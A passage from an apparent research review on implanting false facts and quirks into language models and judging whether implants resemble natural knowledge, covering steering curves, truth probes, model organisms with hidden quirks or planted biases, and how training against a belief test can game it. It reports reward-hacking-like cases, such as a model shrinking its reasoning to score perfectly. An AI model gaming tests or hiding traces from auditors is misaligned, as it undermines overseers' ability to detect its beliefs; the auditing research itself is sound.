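An implanted fact can also respond less to steering than a natural one. If the model had learned to recite 450°F as a stock phrase, the implanted fact's curve might stay near 0.95 while the natural fact's fell, because the model's answer would not depend on the truth direction.

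The curve may differ between kinds of answer. Steering the model towards "false" could change its verdict on "cakes bake at 450°F" but not the code it writes for a smart oven, so researchers should measure both.

### Information a model has but doesn't use

A probe can show that a model's activations contain information about truth, while steering tests whether the model uses that information. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a probe could read truth from the activations, but steering along one probe direction barely affected the answers. Answer rates changed by at most 0.019 in a Gemma model and 0.041 in a Qwen model, with no consistent sign.

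*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found something similar for a direction that separates correct answers from incorrect ones. Pushing activations either way along it had much the same effect, and the few answers that changed came mostly from the same handful of borderline questions. If a model uses a direction to mark truth, opposite pushes should have opposite effects. Researchers should also compare the results with those from a random vector of equal length at right angles to *v*, as *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) does.

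The way researchers find the direction matters too. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) reports that probes trained without a penalty on large weights tend to favour features that the model doesn't use. The paper tests a direction for birth year by taking the model's activations for one person and copying their value along that direction into its activations for another. If the model uses the direction, its answer about the second person should move towards the first person's decade of birth.

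Steering too close to the output can make the criterion trivially easy to pass. Suppose nothing after the steered layer matters except the final step, which scores each word by a dot product with the activation. Ignoring the rescaling that real models apply first, the log-odds of answering "TRUE" rather than "FALSE" are

(*w*_TRUE − *w*_FALSE)·*h* + α(*w*_TRUE − *w*_FALSE)·*v*

The second term is the same for every statement, so every fact has the same slope, whether or not the model believes it. Researchers need to steer early enough for later layers to process the change. They should also vary the question, since a vector that only makes the word "TRUE" more likely has the wrong effect when the right answer is "FALSE".

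### Truth directions before and after post-training

Post-training is the further training that turns a base model, trained only to predict text, into an assistant. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a truth direction from the base model still works after post-training.

The researchers computed difference-of-means directions for the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The models read four labelled examples and a new statement, then answered "TRUE" or "FALSE". The researchers added or subtracted the direction to flip the answer, always testing on a dataset they had not used to find the direction.

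For false statements, they scored the result as

(*P*_after − *P*_before) / (1 − *P*_before)

where *P* is the average probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE". If steering raised *P* from −0.80 to 0.82, for instance, the score would be 1.62/1.80, or 0.90. A perfect flip scores 1. They used the mirror image of this formula for true statements.

| Statements | Llama Instruct, own direction | Llama Instruct, base direction | Mistral Instruct, own direction | Mistral Instruct, base direction |
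|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and countries | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Spanish–English translation | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Inventors' home countries | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Classes of animals | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Chemical symbols | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Assorted scientific facts | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.64 |

The base direction did at least as well as the model's own direction in all but one of these comparisons. Results were similar for a Llama model at an intermediate stage of post-training. The base direction's slight advantage may not mean much, since a longer vector has a stronger steering effect and the method as described doesn't set the vectors to equal length.

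This transfer doesn't always work. Du and colleagues ran a similar test with the direction that makes a model refuse requests. Llama Instruct's own direction made it refuse every harmless request, but the base model's direction made it refuse only 8%.

The truth direction therefore persists through ordinary post-training, at least for simple statements in these two model families. So it is reasonable to try a direction from the original model on a model with implanted facts, but researchers should first check that it still steers natural facts there. The intensive character training that Sturgeon and colleagues studied changed the direction more, and other kinds of fine-tuning may too.

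The experiment included no implanted facts, so it can't show how they respond to steering. It also used only one strength in each direction, so it produced no curves. Steering at a single high strength could flip both facts in the invented example and hide the difference between them. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) has the same limitation. It used the most effective layer and strength for each model, and in every model family except Qwen, steering flipped nearly all the answers, both with and without added context. These results can't show whether one group would have flipped at a lower strength than the other.

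### Doses outside the normal range

At very large steering strengths α, any two facts respond alike. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, proved that a standard language model's output stops depending on the prompt as α grows. The model rescales each activation before its final step, so a very large steering term α*v* outweighs everything else. The curves for implanted and natural facts must therefore end at the same point, and agreement there is no evidence that the facts are represented alike.

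Their experiments on eleven models also show why researchers shouldn't track only a single word's probability. As steering strength increased, the probability that a response expressed the target concept mostly followed an S-shaped curve, but the probability of most individual words related to the concept rose to a peak and then fell. If "450" became less likely under strong steering, the cause might be too much steering rather than weaker belief in the fact.

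Even moderate interventions can produce activations that the model would never compute on its own. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose all natural activations lie within a circle of radius *r* centred on the origin. Combining the first coordinate of (*r*, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, *r*) gives (*r*, *r*), which lies outside the circle, about 1.4*r* from its centre. They also found that three common methods, including one that shifts activations along a single average difference, moved a language model's activations away from their natural distribution.

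They consider a shift away from natural activations harmless to a claim about behaviour if later layers ignore it, but not if it activates a hidden pathway. They reduced the problem by adding a training term that keeps the altered activations close to natural ones. This works for trained interventions, but a fixed steering vector isn't trained, so researchers have to limit its strength instead.

A natural limit on steering strength is the distance between the average activations of true and false statements. If true statements average 3 along the truth direction and false ones average −3, subtracting 6 moves a typical true statement to where false ones normally lie. Subtracting 12 moves it to −9, where there may be no natural statements. In the experiment by Du and colleagues, a strength of 1 equals this distance, but they steered Llama at layers 8 to 12. Each layer passes its activations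 on to the next, so the shifts could have added up to several times the distance.

Researchers can check whether a steering strength is reasonable by comparing steered activations with the natural variation at the same token, as *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) did. The steered activations' cosine similarity to the originals stayed above 0.99 and their lengths stayed within 10% of normal, both inside the natural range. Changing the next token's activations disturbed them about as much but had a very different effect on the model's stated confidence, so general disruption could not explain the main result.

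Side effects can limit the usable steering strength to below the point where the steering effect peaks. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) steered a model towards answering from the text it was given. The model's score rose from 0.467 without steering to 0.584 at a dose of 30, then fell to 0.562 at 40, while random directions had almost no effect. But the largest dose that passed all the checks for side effects was 20. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), at least 88% of responses were valid at strengths up to 2, but fewer than 68% were valid at a strength of 4.

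### Pathways the model doesn't normally use

A vector can change an answer in the expected way without acting on anything the model normally uses. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates this with a tiny network that copies its input. The network turns an input *x* into three hidden values, (*x*, 0, *x*), and outputs twice the second value plus the third. The first value has no effect on the output, and the second is always zero.

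For an input of 1, the hidden values are (1, 0, 1) and the output is 1. Suppose a researcher patches in activations from a run with an input of 5, but only along the direction halfway between the first two values. The hidden values become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This direction seems to carry the input, although the network passes the input through the third value.

Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in a real model, GPT-2 XL. Patching along single directions in its feedforward networks could change the answer to a factual prompt, for example from Paris to Rome. Patching no longer had this effect when they removed the part of each direction that can't influence the output. They also showed that ROME edits can work in nearly the same way, which may explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts at layers where tracing had not located them.

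*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) objects that the proposed test is too strict. In the tiny network, even the third value fails it, because removing the part that can't influence the output removes 80% of the effect. Wu, Geiger and colleagues also consider the evidence from real models weak, since patching feedforward directions in one task changed at most 4.2% of the answers. Makelov and colleagues had argued for measuring log-odds instead, because one component may supply only part of a signal.

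The objection is weaker for steering. Researchers usually steer the residual stream, the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to, and earlier layers can affect later ones only through it. Makelov and colleagues tested this in a task where GPT-2 had to choose between two names. They measured how much of the model's preference for the right name a patch removed, where 100% means the two names became equally likely on average. Removing the part of a feedforward direction that was irrelevant to the output reduced its effect from 47% to 14%. Under a similar check, the effect of a direction in the residual stream fell only from 141% to 128%.

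Using a difference-of-means vector also offers some protection. It gives no weight to a value that is always zero, because that value is the same for true and false statements. A vector trained to change the output lacks this protection, so researchers should avoid using one to compare implanted and natural facts.

### Differences between inputs

The same steering vector can have opposite effects on different questions. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) steered Llama 2 7B on 36 sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly about an assistant's behaviour and attitudes. On average, steering had the intended effect, but about a third of the individual answers moved in the opposite direction. That share ranged from 3% to 50% across the sets.

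Steering worked better when the pairs of examples differed in similar directions and the positive and negative activations overlapped little. Researchers can measure both before they steer an implant. If natural baking facts don't respond consistently to the truth direction, researchers can't learn much about the cake implant from this test. Ying and colleagues found that domain-specific directions steered better than a general one, so a direction derived from cooking statements might work better.

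This variation also means a comparison needs many facts. Suppose the slope of the log-odds varies between facts with a standard deviation of 1, matching doesn't reduce that variation, and a difference of 0.5 is too small to matter. If implanted and natural facts respond identically on average, researchers would need about 70 matched pairs for an 80% chance of showing that any average difference is smaller than 0.5. Slocum and colleagues used 24 false facts in their main experiments. Researchers should also plot individual curves, because a smooth average can hide sudden changes, as *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* (2026) warns about its own results.

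### Matching the starting point

Under steering, the probabilities of two facts can follow different curves if they start at different values, even if their log-odds shift equally. Lowering the log-odds by 2 takes a probability of 0.99 to 0.93, but 0.70 to 0.24. An implanted fact could therefore look resistant to steering only because its probability started higher. This is a real risk with SDF, which can leave a model unusually sure of an implant.

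Measuring changes in log-odds helps, but the size of the change may still depend on how confident the model was before steering. Ying and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B along truth directions and measured the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of an incorrect one. The effects were minimal when the model initially favoured the incorrect answer and largest when it was already confident in the correct one. Natural controls should therefore start at about the same probability as the implant, even if this limits researchers to very well-known facts.

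The model rescales each activation before processing it, so the same steering vector has roughly half the effect on an activation twice as long. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) set its doses as multiples of the average activation length after a pilot without this adjustment gave negligible or inconsistent effects. If implanted statements have longer activations than their controls, researchers should report the curves with and without scaling the doses this way.

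### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have compared dose-response curves for implanted and matched natural facts. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* steered models implanted with false facts, but it used vectors that reveal the topic of the fine-tuning rather than a truth direction.

The experiment would need little beyond existing models and methods. Researchers could extract a truth direction from natural statements, confirm that it still works after the implant, and vary the steering strength in both directions. They should include implanted truths as a control.

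The transfer of steering vectors between base and post-trained models suggests that researchers could use the same vector to steer the original model's belief in 350°F and the edited model's belief in 450°F. The two claims match closely in topic and wording. Steering natural facts in both models would show how much the fine-tuning had changed the response to steering in general.

Facts in a system prompt would be a convenient first test of the criterion, because they require no training and models are known to abandon them easily. If the curves for these facts were no steeper than those for natural facts, the criterion would probably be a poor measure of how firmly a model holds a fact.

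### Reading the curves

If the curves match at reasonable steering strengths and steering in opposite directions has opposite effects, the model's assertion of the implanted fact depends on the truth direction about as much as its assertion of natural facts does. This is better evidence of belief than a truth probe's output because it tests whether the model uses the truth mark. But the implant may still carry a trace of its training, since a trace that later layers ignore doesn't affect the curve. If researchers measured only "TRUE" and "FALSE" answers, a match is also weak evidence about whether the model would act on the fact.

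If the curves differ because implants as a group yield to steering at lower doses than natural facts with the same starting confidence, the model probably holds the implants less firmly, and they are a poor choice for simulating a real belief. If implants barely respond while matched natural facts do, the model may be repeating the implants without relying on its representation of truth, which would make them unsuitable for testing a lie detector. If the matched natural facts don't respond consistently either, the test has failed and can't be used to judge the implants.

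## How training choices change the scores, and what happens when a test is trained against

A trained model's score on each of these criteria depends on how researchers trained it as well as on the implanted fact. Suppose the score is the sum of how closely the implant resembles natural knowledge and an error from the training recipe. Testing a single model gives only the total, so researchers can't separate the two. Another team that implants the same fact with different documents or a different training objective may get a different score, even if its implant resembles natural knowledge just as closely.

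When researchers choose the recipe with the highest score, that score tends to be too high. Suppose they try 20 recipes, and each score is the recipe's true likeness plus an independent error, both with a standard deviation of 1 across recipes. The best score will be about 2.6 above average, but only half of that lead, 1.3, will come from likeness. The chosen recipe still tends to be better than average, but its lead looks twice as large as it is.

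If a model is trained directly on the score, the score may stop measuring how closely implanted knowledge resembles naturally learned knowledge, because training favors the smallest weight changes that raise the score. If hiding a sign of doubt takes a smaller change than removing the doubt, training will tend to hide the sign, which raises the score without increasing the resemblance.

### Three quirks and seven training methods

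Incidental choices can matter a great deal. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, gave small models three harmless quirks: asserting eight false facts about baking cakes (including the 450°F oven), favouring Italian dishes whenever food comes up, and mentioning submarines in any military context. They used OLMo 2 1B, whose developers have published all its training data, and Gemma 3 1B. They implanted each quirk in four main ways:

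- Transcript training continues a finished model's training on example chats that display the quirk.
- SDF trains the finished model on documents that take the quirk for granted.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) gives the finished model pairs of answers and trains it to make the one with the quirk more likely relative to the other.
- Integrated DPO goes back to an earlier version of the model and repeats its original preference training, with the quirk mixed into a small part of the data.

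The researchers ran each of the first three methods with and without an equal amount of unrelated data, which makes seven methods in all. Including repeat runs and an extra dataset, they trained 61 models.

A stronger quirk is easier to find, so they adjusted the learning rate and the amount of data until all versions of a given quirk appeared about equally often in answers to relevant prompts. In OLMo, the false baking facts appeared in 23% to 31% of answers, the Italian food quirk in 9% to 15%, and the submarine quirk in 75% to 81%. The baking facts therefore received light training, with the unmixed SDF version trained on 960 documents, compared with the 40,000 that Slocum and colleagues recommend.

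The researchers then tried to read the quirks from the difference between each model's activations and those of a version without the quirk. They used steering, the logit lens, the Jacobian lens and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. For the oracles and steering, a separate model that hadn't been told the quirk guessed it from the output. For the two lenses, a judge that had been told the quirk added up the probability of related words.

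Logit-lens scores differed greatly between training methods. For the submarine quirk, the logit lens gave related words a total probability of 0.69 after unmixed transcript training, but only 0.03 after integrated DPO. By the same measure, the cake quirk was most readable after SDF, whose two versions scored 0.021 and 0.024, about ten times the next highest score. However, many of the logit-lens scores were within the noise.

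Integrated DPO produced the lowest or second-lowest oracle and steering scores for nearly every quirk on both base models. With the logit lens, one exception was the integrated model with the Italian food quirk, which had the highest score in its group, but at a layer where the scores were not clearly above the noise.

The researchers also trained 96 student models by distillation, in which a student learns from answers written by a teacher that has the quirk. Each student used a different base model from its teacher's, because a student that shares its teacher's base can pick up the teacher's traits from seemingly unrelated data. The students showed their quirks about as often as their teachers did, but the quirks were much harder to read.

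| Models | Correct readings by activation oracles |
|---|---|
| All directly trained models | 41.1% |
| Integrated DPO models only | 10.8% |
| Students of transcript-trained teachers | 28.9% |
| Students of SDF teachers | 21.7% |
| Students of ordinary DPO teachers | 6.0% |
| Students of integrated DPO teachers | 4.8% |

Other choices had less predictable effects. Mixing in unrelated data made the quirk clearly harder for the oracles to read in two of eight OLMo comparisons, clearly easier in two and about the same in four, whereas Minder and colleagues had found that such mixing reliably weakened the trace. When Szablewski and colleagues generated the submarine data from scratch instead of adapting existing datasets, the quirk generally became harder to read even though it appeared about as often. Changing the base model sometimes changed how the methods ranked. Shuffling the training data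 made little difference, though Szablewski and colleagues tested this only on the cake quirk.

The ranking also depends on what an auditor can see. The oracles did about equally well on every version of the Italian food quirk when they had no reference model to compare against, but their results varied very widely between versions when they had one. The researchers also tried a sparse autoencoder on 12 of the Gemma models, but only one model scored above the noise level (0.062 against 0.057) when the prompts were unrelated to the quirk.

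A score from one training recipe is weak evidence about implanted facts in general. An SDF implant may fail a test for traces because of its training recipe, and one that passes may fail on a different base model.

### Integrated training as a stand-in for natural learning

Integrated DPO comes closest to natural learning because the model learns the quirk during its original training, alongside the usual training data. The result approximates the model that would have resulted if its developers' data had happened to contain the quirk. Ordinary SDF, by contrast, adds the implanted facts in a separate stage at the end.

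The approximation is still rough. The cake data made up about 2.4% of the preference pairs (roughly 9,000), far more than a model would normally see about one set of baking rules at that stage. Models also learn most facts by predicting text in pretraining, not by learning to prefer one answer over another. Szablewski and colleagues expect quirks to be harder to detect the earlier they enter training. If so, even implants made with integrated DPO are too easy to find.

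An implant can be hard to read without being like natural knowledge. The experiment compares implants only with one another, so it has no natural fact as a baseline. In distillation, a student model learns from another model's chat answers, which is hardly a natural way to acquire a fact, yet the students' quirks were among the hardest to read. The researchers suggest that ordinary implants are easy to read partly because their training data has an odd style, which a student avoids by learning from its teacher's normal-sounding answers. Distillation would then remove an artefact without necessarily making the model believe anything.

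Two of the three quirks are also habits rather than beliefs, and a model that gives the false baking advice less than a third of the time may not believe it. A full-strength SDF implant in a larger model could behave differently. The obvious next experiment would mix documents about one false fact into an open model's pretraining data, then run truth probes, steering tests and methods for finding traces. It would cost much more than fine-tuning, but a 1-billion-parameter model should be enough for a first attempt.

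### Scores for naturalness

In *How to train your model organism*, Wang and colleagues try to measure directly how natural a model organism is. They score its general knowledge and the quality of its chat answers as fractions of the original model's scores, and add two scores for naturalness:

activation naturalness = 1 − *d*ₐ

reasoning naturalness = min(2(1 − *d*ᵣ), 1)

*d*ₐ is based on the average activation difference on general text, which Minder and colleagues also used. This difference is translated into 20 words at each of the first five positions, and *d*ₐ is the share of those words that a judge considers relevant to what the organism was trained on. For *d*ᵣ, both models write out their reasoning on maths questions that both answer correctly. A judge that has seen a few examples from each model then tries to tell which model wrote which, and *d*ᵣ is the judge's accuracy.

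If 25 of the 100 words relate to baking, activation naturalness is 0.75. If the judge identifies the writer 60% of the time, reasoning naturalness is 0.80, and if the judge does no better than guessing (50%), it is 1. With 100 questions, luck moves the judge's accuracy by about 5 percentage points, which moves the score by 0.10. Because the score can't exceed 1, a perfectly natural model will average slightly below 1.

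Wang and colleagues re-examined two sets of models released by other teams. One was Pando, in which small Gemma models learn a hidden rule for whether to recommend buying a car. The 80 Pando models they tested followed their rules well, but their average reasoning naturalness was only 0.47. When the researchers retrained the models on the same rules with DPO, the score rose substantially, as the judge's accuracy fell from about 77% to about 55%.

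The other set was the OLMo models from the lottery. The SDF cake model trained with added web text had an activation naturalness of 0.75, and the one trained without it had 0.78. Words such as "Cooking" and "recipe" appeared in the difference for these two models. The five other cake models scored almost exactly 1. The SDF versions of the cake quirk also stood out in the logit-lens scores.

Across 19 of the lottery models, a logit lens applied to the organism alone tended to find the quirk more successfully in more natural models, contrary to what one might expect. Its success had a rank correlation of 0.76 with general knowledge, 0.61 with chat quality and 0.58 with reasoning naturalness, but only 0.01 with activation naturalness.

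The training method probably explains most of this pattern. DPO models scored higher on the two capability measures and on readability than models trained on transcripts or documents, so the correlation may be weak evidence about naturalness. An audit of 163 medical models with planted biases found no consistent direction for the correlation. Models biased by a patient's race tended to be easier to read with the Jacobian lens when their medical accuracy was better (correlation 0.49), but models biased by gender tended to be harder to read when their chat quality was better (−0.40).

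Pando is also an example of how such a correlation can mislead. In the original release, auditing tools recovered the hidden rule more accurately from more capable models, but this was because some rules were simpler than others. A simple rule is easier to guess, and learning it damages the model less. The same correlation appeared for an auditor that saw only ten of the model's answers, all consistent with the rule, and none of its internals. The model's general capability couldn't have helped that auditor. Once Wang and colleagues controlled for rule complexity, the correlations fell close to zero.

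The main Pando analysis avoided this problem by comparing each model with its retrained version, which followed the same rule. The logit lens still improved most where general knowledge and chat quality had recovered most. An interpretability method can therefore look worse than it is when the model is damaged, or better than it is when there is a readable trace.

### Does merging make an implant more natural or only fainter?

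To improve the scores, Wang and colleagues move a trained model's weights part of the way back towards the original:

*W* = (1 − *q*)*W*₀ + *qW*₁

Here *W*₀ is the original model, *W*₁ is the trained one, and *q* is between 0 and 1. For a model trained with LoRA, this just multiplies the added matrices by *q*.

The researchers tested merging on the medical models. In one model biased towards aggressive treatment for young patients, lowering *q* from 1 towards 0 raised the medical accuracy score from 0.82 to 0.97 and reasoning naturalness from 0.91 to 1. The bias was as strong at *q* = 0.8 as in the fully trained model, and fell below the researchers' threshold only at 0.6 and lower. Merged models had the best average combined score for all three biases, but beat unmerged DPO models by only 0.003 to 0.012.

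These scores can't show whether the implant has become more natural. They compare each model with the original, so a model with nothing implanted would get a perfect score. Requiring a minimum rate of biased answers rules out that case, but not a weak implant that barely meets the minimum.

To see how this could happen, suppose the original model gives 450°F log-odds of −4, training adds 8, and a challenge from the user subtracts 3. Suppose also that merging scales both the training's effect and its trace in proportion to *q*, which should be roughly right for small weight changes.

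| *q* | Size of the trace | Probability of 450°F | Probability when challenged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.92 | 0.35 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.69 | 0.10 |

At *q* = 0.8, the model still nearly always gives the implanted answer, but its resistance to the challenge has halved. In this case, merging has made the trace smaller but left it otherwise unchanged, so an auditor could restore its original size by multiplying the activation difference by 1.25.

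Real networks are not linear, so merging might remove side effects faster than it weakens the implant. The medical results fit that explanation too, since accuracy and reasoning recovered before the bias weakened. But all the unmerged medical models already had an activation naturalness of at least 0.98, so there was almost no trace for merging to remove. The SDF cake models, at about 0.75, would be a much better test. Researchers could compare a merged model with one trained for a shorter time, after matching them on how well the implanted fact withstands challenges. If the merged model had the smaller trace, merging would be doing more than weakening the implant.

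Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their scores are only proxies for realism and that developers could over-optimise for them. That risk is higher if developers choose *q* using the same scores they report.

### Training a model to pass a test of belief

Sutradhar and Roger provide the clearest case of direct optimisation. In their hybrid method, prompt-conditioned SDF, the model takes its fact from a marked slot in the prompt. They measure success by the belief rate, the share of answers that act on the fact without mentioning the prompt as its source. Training on only 100 facts raised the belief rate from 0.09 to 0.65, and training on 10,000 raised it to 0.86.

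Those gains came from training on documents, not on the belief rate. But the models still sometimes wrote phrases like "the provided facts state that", so the researchers added reinforcement learning. The model answers questions about a fact in the slot, and a judge reads each answer with its reasoning. An answer earns 1 if it treats the fact as true and never mentions the slot or the system prompt, and 0 otherwise. This reward is nearly the same as the belief rate.

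Earlier versions of the reward failed in revealing ways:

- When the reward gave credit for indirect references to the prompt, the share of answers following the fact reached 0.95. On direct questions about new facts, 78% to 93% of those answers still cited the prompt.
- When the reward required at least 200 characters of reasoning, 17% of the answers that passed did not express genuine belief.
- At a higher learning rate, the model's reasoning shrank to almost nothing and its belief rate reached a perfect 1.0.

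A model that writes no reasoning has little opportunity to mention its prompt, so it could get the perfect score with any depth of belief, including none.

The final version worked better, partly because the researchers added ordinary questions and rewarded the model for answering them as the original model would. It brought the belief rate level with ordinary SDF on some tests, including ones with kinds of question the model had not been trained on. But the gains were uneven. When a user twice insisted that the implanted fact was wrong, the original model held on to it in 0.6% of conversations, the prompt-conditioned model in 47% and the version with reinforcement learning in 55%. Models trained on one fact with ordinary SDF did so more often than any of these. When questions assumed the true fact, reinforcement learning made the model slightly less likely to stick to the false one.

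Sutradhar and Roger warn that the model may have learned to stop mentioning the slot without believing the fact any more than before. They conclude that training against one of their measures of belief makes that measure harder to trust.

### What the Jacobian lens adds

The reward never used the model's activations, so the researchers could check them separately with the Jacobian lens. The score is the number of the lens's top ten words that appear on a list of English and Chinese terms such as "false", "mistaken" and "deceive", averaged over the middle layers.

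At the point where the model has just finished reading the fact, the scores were:

| Model | False fact in the slot | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.534 | 0.007 for a true fact |
| Ordinary SDF, reading its own implanted fact | 0.006 | 0.324 for facts implanted in other models |
| Prompt-conditioned SDF | 0.013 | 0.010 for a true fact |

Refitting the lens on each trained model did not change the conclusions, so the low scores don't come from using a lens that no longer fits.

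In another, less reassuring control, the researchers put simple false statements from an existing dataset into the system prompt, without the slot. The original model scored 1.74 on these, but the trained models scored only 0.31 to 0.34. When the statements were inside the slot, the trained models scored almost zero. Training had therefore lowered the scores for falsehoods in the system prompt even outside the slot. The slot may lead the model to believe what is in it, or it may only suppress whatever the lens detects.

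One way to separate these possibilities is to check whether the score predicts behaviour from fact to fact. The model trained with reinforcement learning was less likely to maintain facts with higher falsity scores when the user objected (rank correlation −0.37). In the model without reinforcement learning, the correlation was 0.03. The lens therefore still detected something relevant after the reward had made the belief rate less trustworthy, but it shouldn't be relied on alone because it didn't predict behaviour in the model without reinforcement learning.

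Ordinary SDF implants a single fact most firmly, but it also did the most damage to the model's general ability to tell real things from invented ones. The researchers measured this ability as the probability that a model called real things real, minus the probability that it called invented things real, so a perfect score is 1. On newly invented names, such as a mineral called orrenite, the original model scored 0.938, the prompt-conditioned model scored 0.842, and the ordinary SDF models averaged 0.620. The ordinary SDF models remained confident about real things, but gave invented ones a 34% chance of being real, up from 1%.

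### Which criteria are easiest to satisfy without the likeness?

The table ranks the six main criteria from easiest to hardest to game. The evidence is mostly indirect, and the order of the last three is a judgement.

| Criterion | How an implant could pass without the likeness | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Representational similarity | Train on the score, or change the model so little that the implant fails | Shown for networks in general by Davari and colleagues, argued for implants |
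| Shared location | Write the fact into the expected layer | Shown with ROME, whose edits do much worse on reversed questions |
| Truth probe | Supply a persuasive prompt, or train activations to move along the probe's direction | Shown for prompts, argued for training |
| Feature overlap | Match the topic and wording, and leave the difference where the dictionary can't represent it | Argued |
| Response to steering | Train the model to give the expected answer at each steering strength | Argued |
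| Adversarial probe | Leave a difference that is non-linear or appears only at other layers | Argued |

A truth probe is easy to game because its direction is fixed before the implant is tested. Training could shift the representation of the implanted statement along that direction at the probed layer without affecting what later layers compute. An adversarial probe is harder to game because researchers fit it after the implant, so it can detect whatever difference remains. With only 20 implanted facts to fit it on, the probe loses much of that advantage, and the criterion becomes one of the easier ones to pass.

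Another reason steering is hard to game is that an implanted fact can respond like a natural one, at every steering strength and in several kinds of answer, only if it depends on the truth direction in much the same way. That dependence is most of what the criterion is meant to establish. This assumes that researchers don't steer only near the output or accept only "TRUE" and "FALSE" as answers.

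A model trained to score well on an internal measure can also gain the property that the measure is meant to detect. Dai and colleagues trained a model to make new facts available in its middle layers, and it also got better at two-step questions, which the added training term did not include. The result is credible because the model improved on this separate task.

### Keeping some tests back

The usual defence is to hold out some tests, never using them to train a model or choose a recipe. Researchers might develop an implant using truth probes and belief questions, then check it once with steering and a newly trained adversarial probe. In the earlier example with 20 recipes, the winner would score about 1.3 above average on a fresh test with unrelated errors, matching its true lead in likeness.

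A fresh test is a weaker defence when it makes the same mistakes as the first. If half the variance of the first test's error also appears in the second, the winner will score about 2.0 above average on the fresh test. Sutradhar and Roger used new facts and new kinds of question for their main evaluations, but still counted an answer as a success only if it didn't mention the prompt, so a model that has learned never to mention its prompt will do better on all of them. The Jacobian lens is more independent because it reads activations, though a model trained to avoid writing about doubt could also become less likely to put doubt into words internally.

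Held-out tests also become less reliable with reuse. If researchers see a poor result, adjust the training recipe and run the test again, they are using the test to select the recipe. They should therefore report every recipe they tried and both the first and final held-out results.

No held-out test can detect a difference that none of the available methods measures. As a partial check, researchers could take a deliberately shallow implant, a model that only pretends to believe the fact, and give it the same extra training against the same test. If its score rises as much as the real implant's, the test can no longer distinguish belief from pretence, even if the real implant scores well.

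## Whether the criteria agree with one another

Any single criterion can mislead. For example, a persuasive prompt can make a truth probe classify a fact as true, and weight editing can store a fact in the expected layer without making it usable. Agreement among several criteria would be better evidence that an implanted fact resembles natural knowledge, as long as the criteria don't share a weakness.

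Two criteria can have similar pass rates but pass different facts. Suppose a truth probe and a steering test each pass 60% of implanted facts. If their results were independent, only 36% of the facts would pass both tests, and 48% would pass one and fail the other. Researchers therefore have to apply the criteria to the same facts in the same models and check whether facts that score high on one also score high on another. The correlation also has to be larger than would result just from the tests using similar methods or both responding to some other property of the facts.

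### Separating the trait from the method

Psychologists have a standard tool for this problem. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) proposed measuring each of at least two traits with at least two methods and putting all the correlations in one table. Suppose parents and teachers both rate children for shyness and honesty. If parents' shyness ratings correlate more with their own honesty ratings than with teachers' shyness ratings, the parents' shyness ratings probably reflect their overall opinion of the child more than the child's shyness.

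For implanted facts, one trait could be belief, meaning how firmly the model represents the fact as true. Another could be the trace, meaning how easily researchers can tell that someone implanted the fact. Probes and steering can each measure both traits:

- A truth probe's score measures belief.
- The score of a probe trained to recognise implanted facts measures the trace.
- The steering dose needed to make the model stop asserting the fact also measures belief.
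- Steering along the average activation difference left by fine-tuning measures the trace, by how often the model starts writing about the fact's topic.

The correlations below are invented.

| | Belief, by probe | Trace, by probe | Belief, by steering | Trace, by steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief, by probe | (0.90) | | | |
| Trace, by probe | 0.35 | (0.88) | | |
| Belief, by steering | 0.62 | 0.15 | (0.80) | |
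| Trace, by steering | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.30 | (0.84) |

The numbers in brackets are reliabilities, which estimate how consistent each measure is with itself (Lancaster University, *Multitrait-multimethod matrix*). Researchers could estimate a truth probe's reliability by splitting the questions about each fact into two halves and correlating the scores from each half.

In this example, the two measures of belief correlate at 0.62 and the two measures of the trace at 0.58. Both correlations are well above those between different traits measured by different methods (0.15 and 0.12). They are also above those between different traits measured by the same method (0.35 and 0.30), so the choice of method doesn't explain the agreement. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts this approach to 56 AI benchmarks, checking among other things whether benchmarks for the same concept rank models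 more similarly than benchmarks for different concepts.

If the two measures of belief correlated at only 0.30 while the two probe scores correlated at 0.65, the probe scores would mostly reflect their shared method. That could easily happen, because researchers often take both scores from the same layer, the same token and the same multiple-choice questions, so badly worded questions would affect both.

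Measurement error also lowers the correlation between two measures, so a low correlation can mean that the tests are noisy rather than that they measure different things. The two kinds of belief score correlate at 0.62 and have reliabilities of 0.90 and 0.80, so their estimated correlation without measurement error is 0.62 / √(0.90 × 0.80) = 0.73.

The six main criteria don't all measure the same trait. Truth probes and steering mostly measure belief, adversarial probes can also detect the trace, and location concerns retrieval. A fact can therefore pass a truth probe and fail an adversarial one without contradiction. Researchers have to decide which criteria ought to agree before they look at the correlations.

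### The plausibility confound

Plausible implanted facts tend to pass every test and highly implausible ones tend to fail, so two tests can seem to agree only because both are sensitive to plausibility. The table gives invented scores for eight implants.

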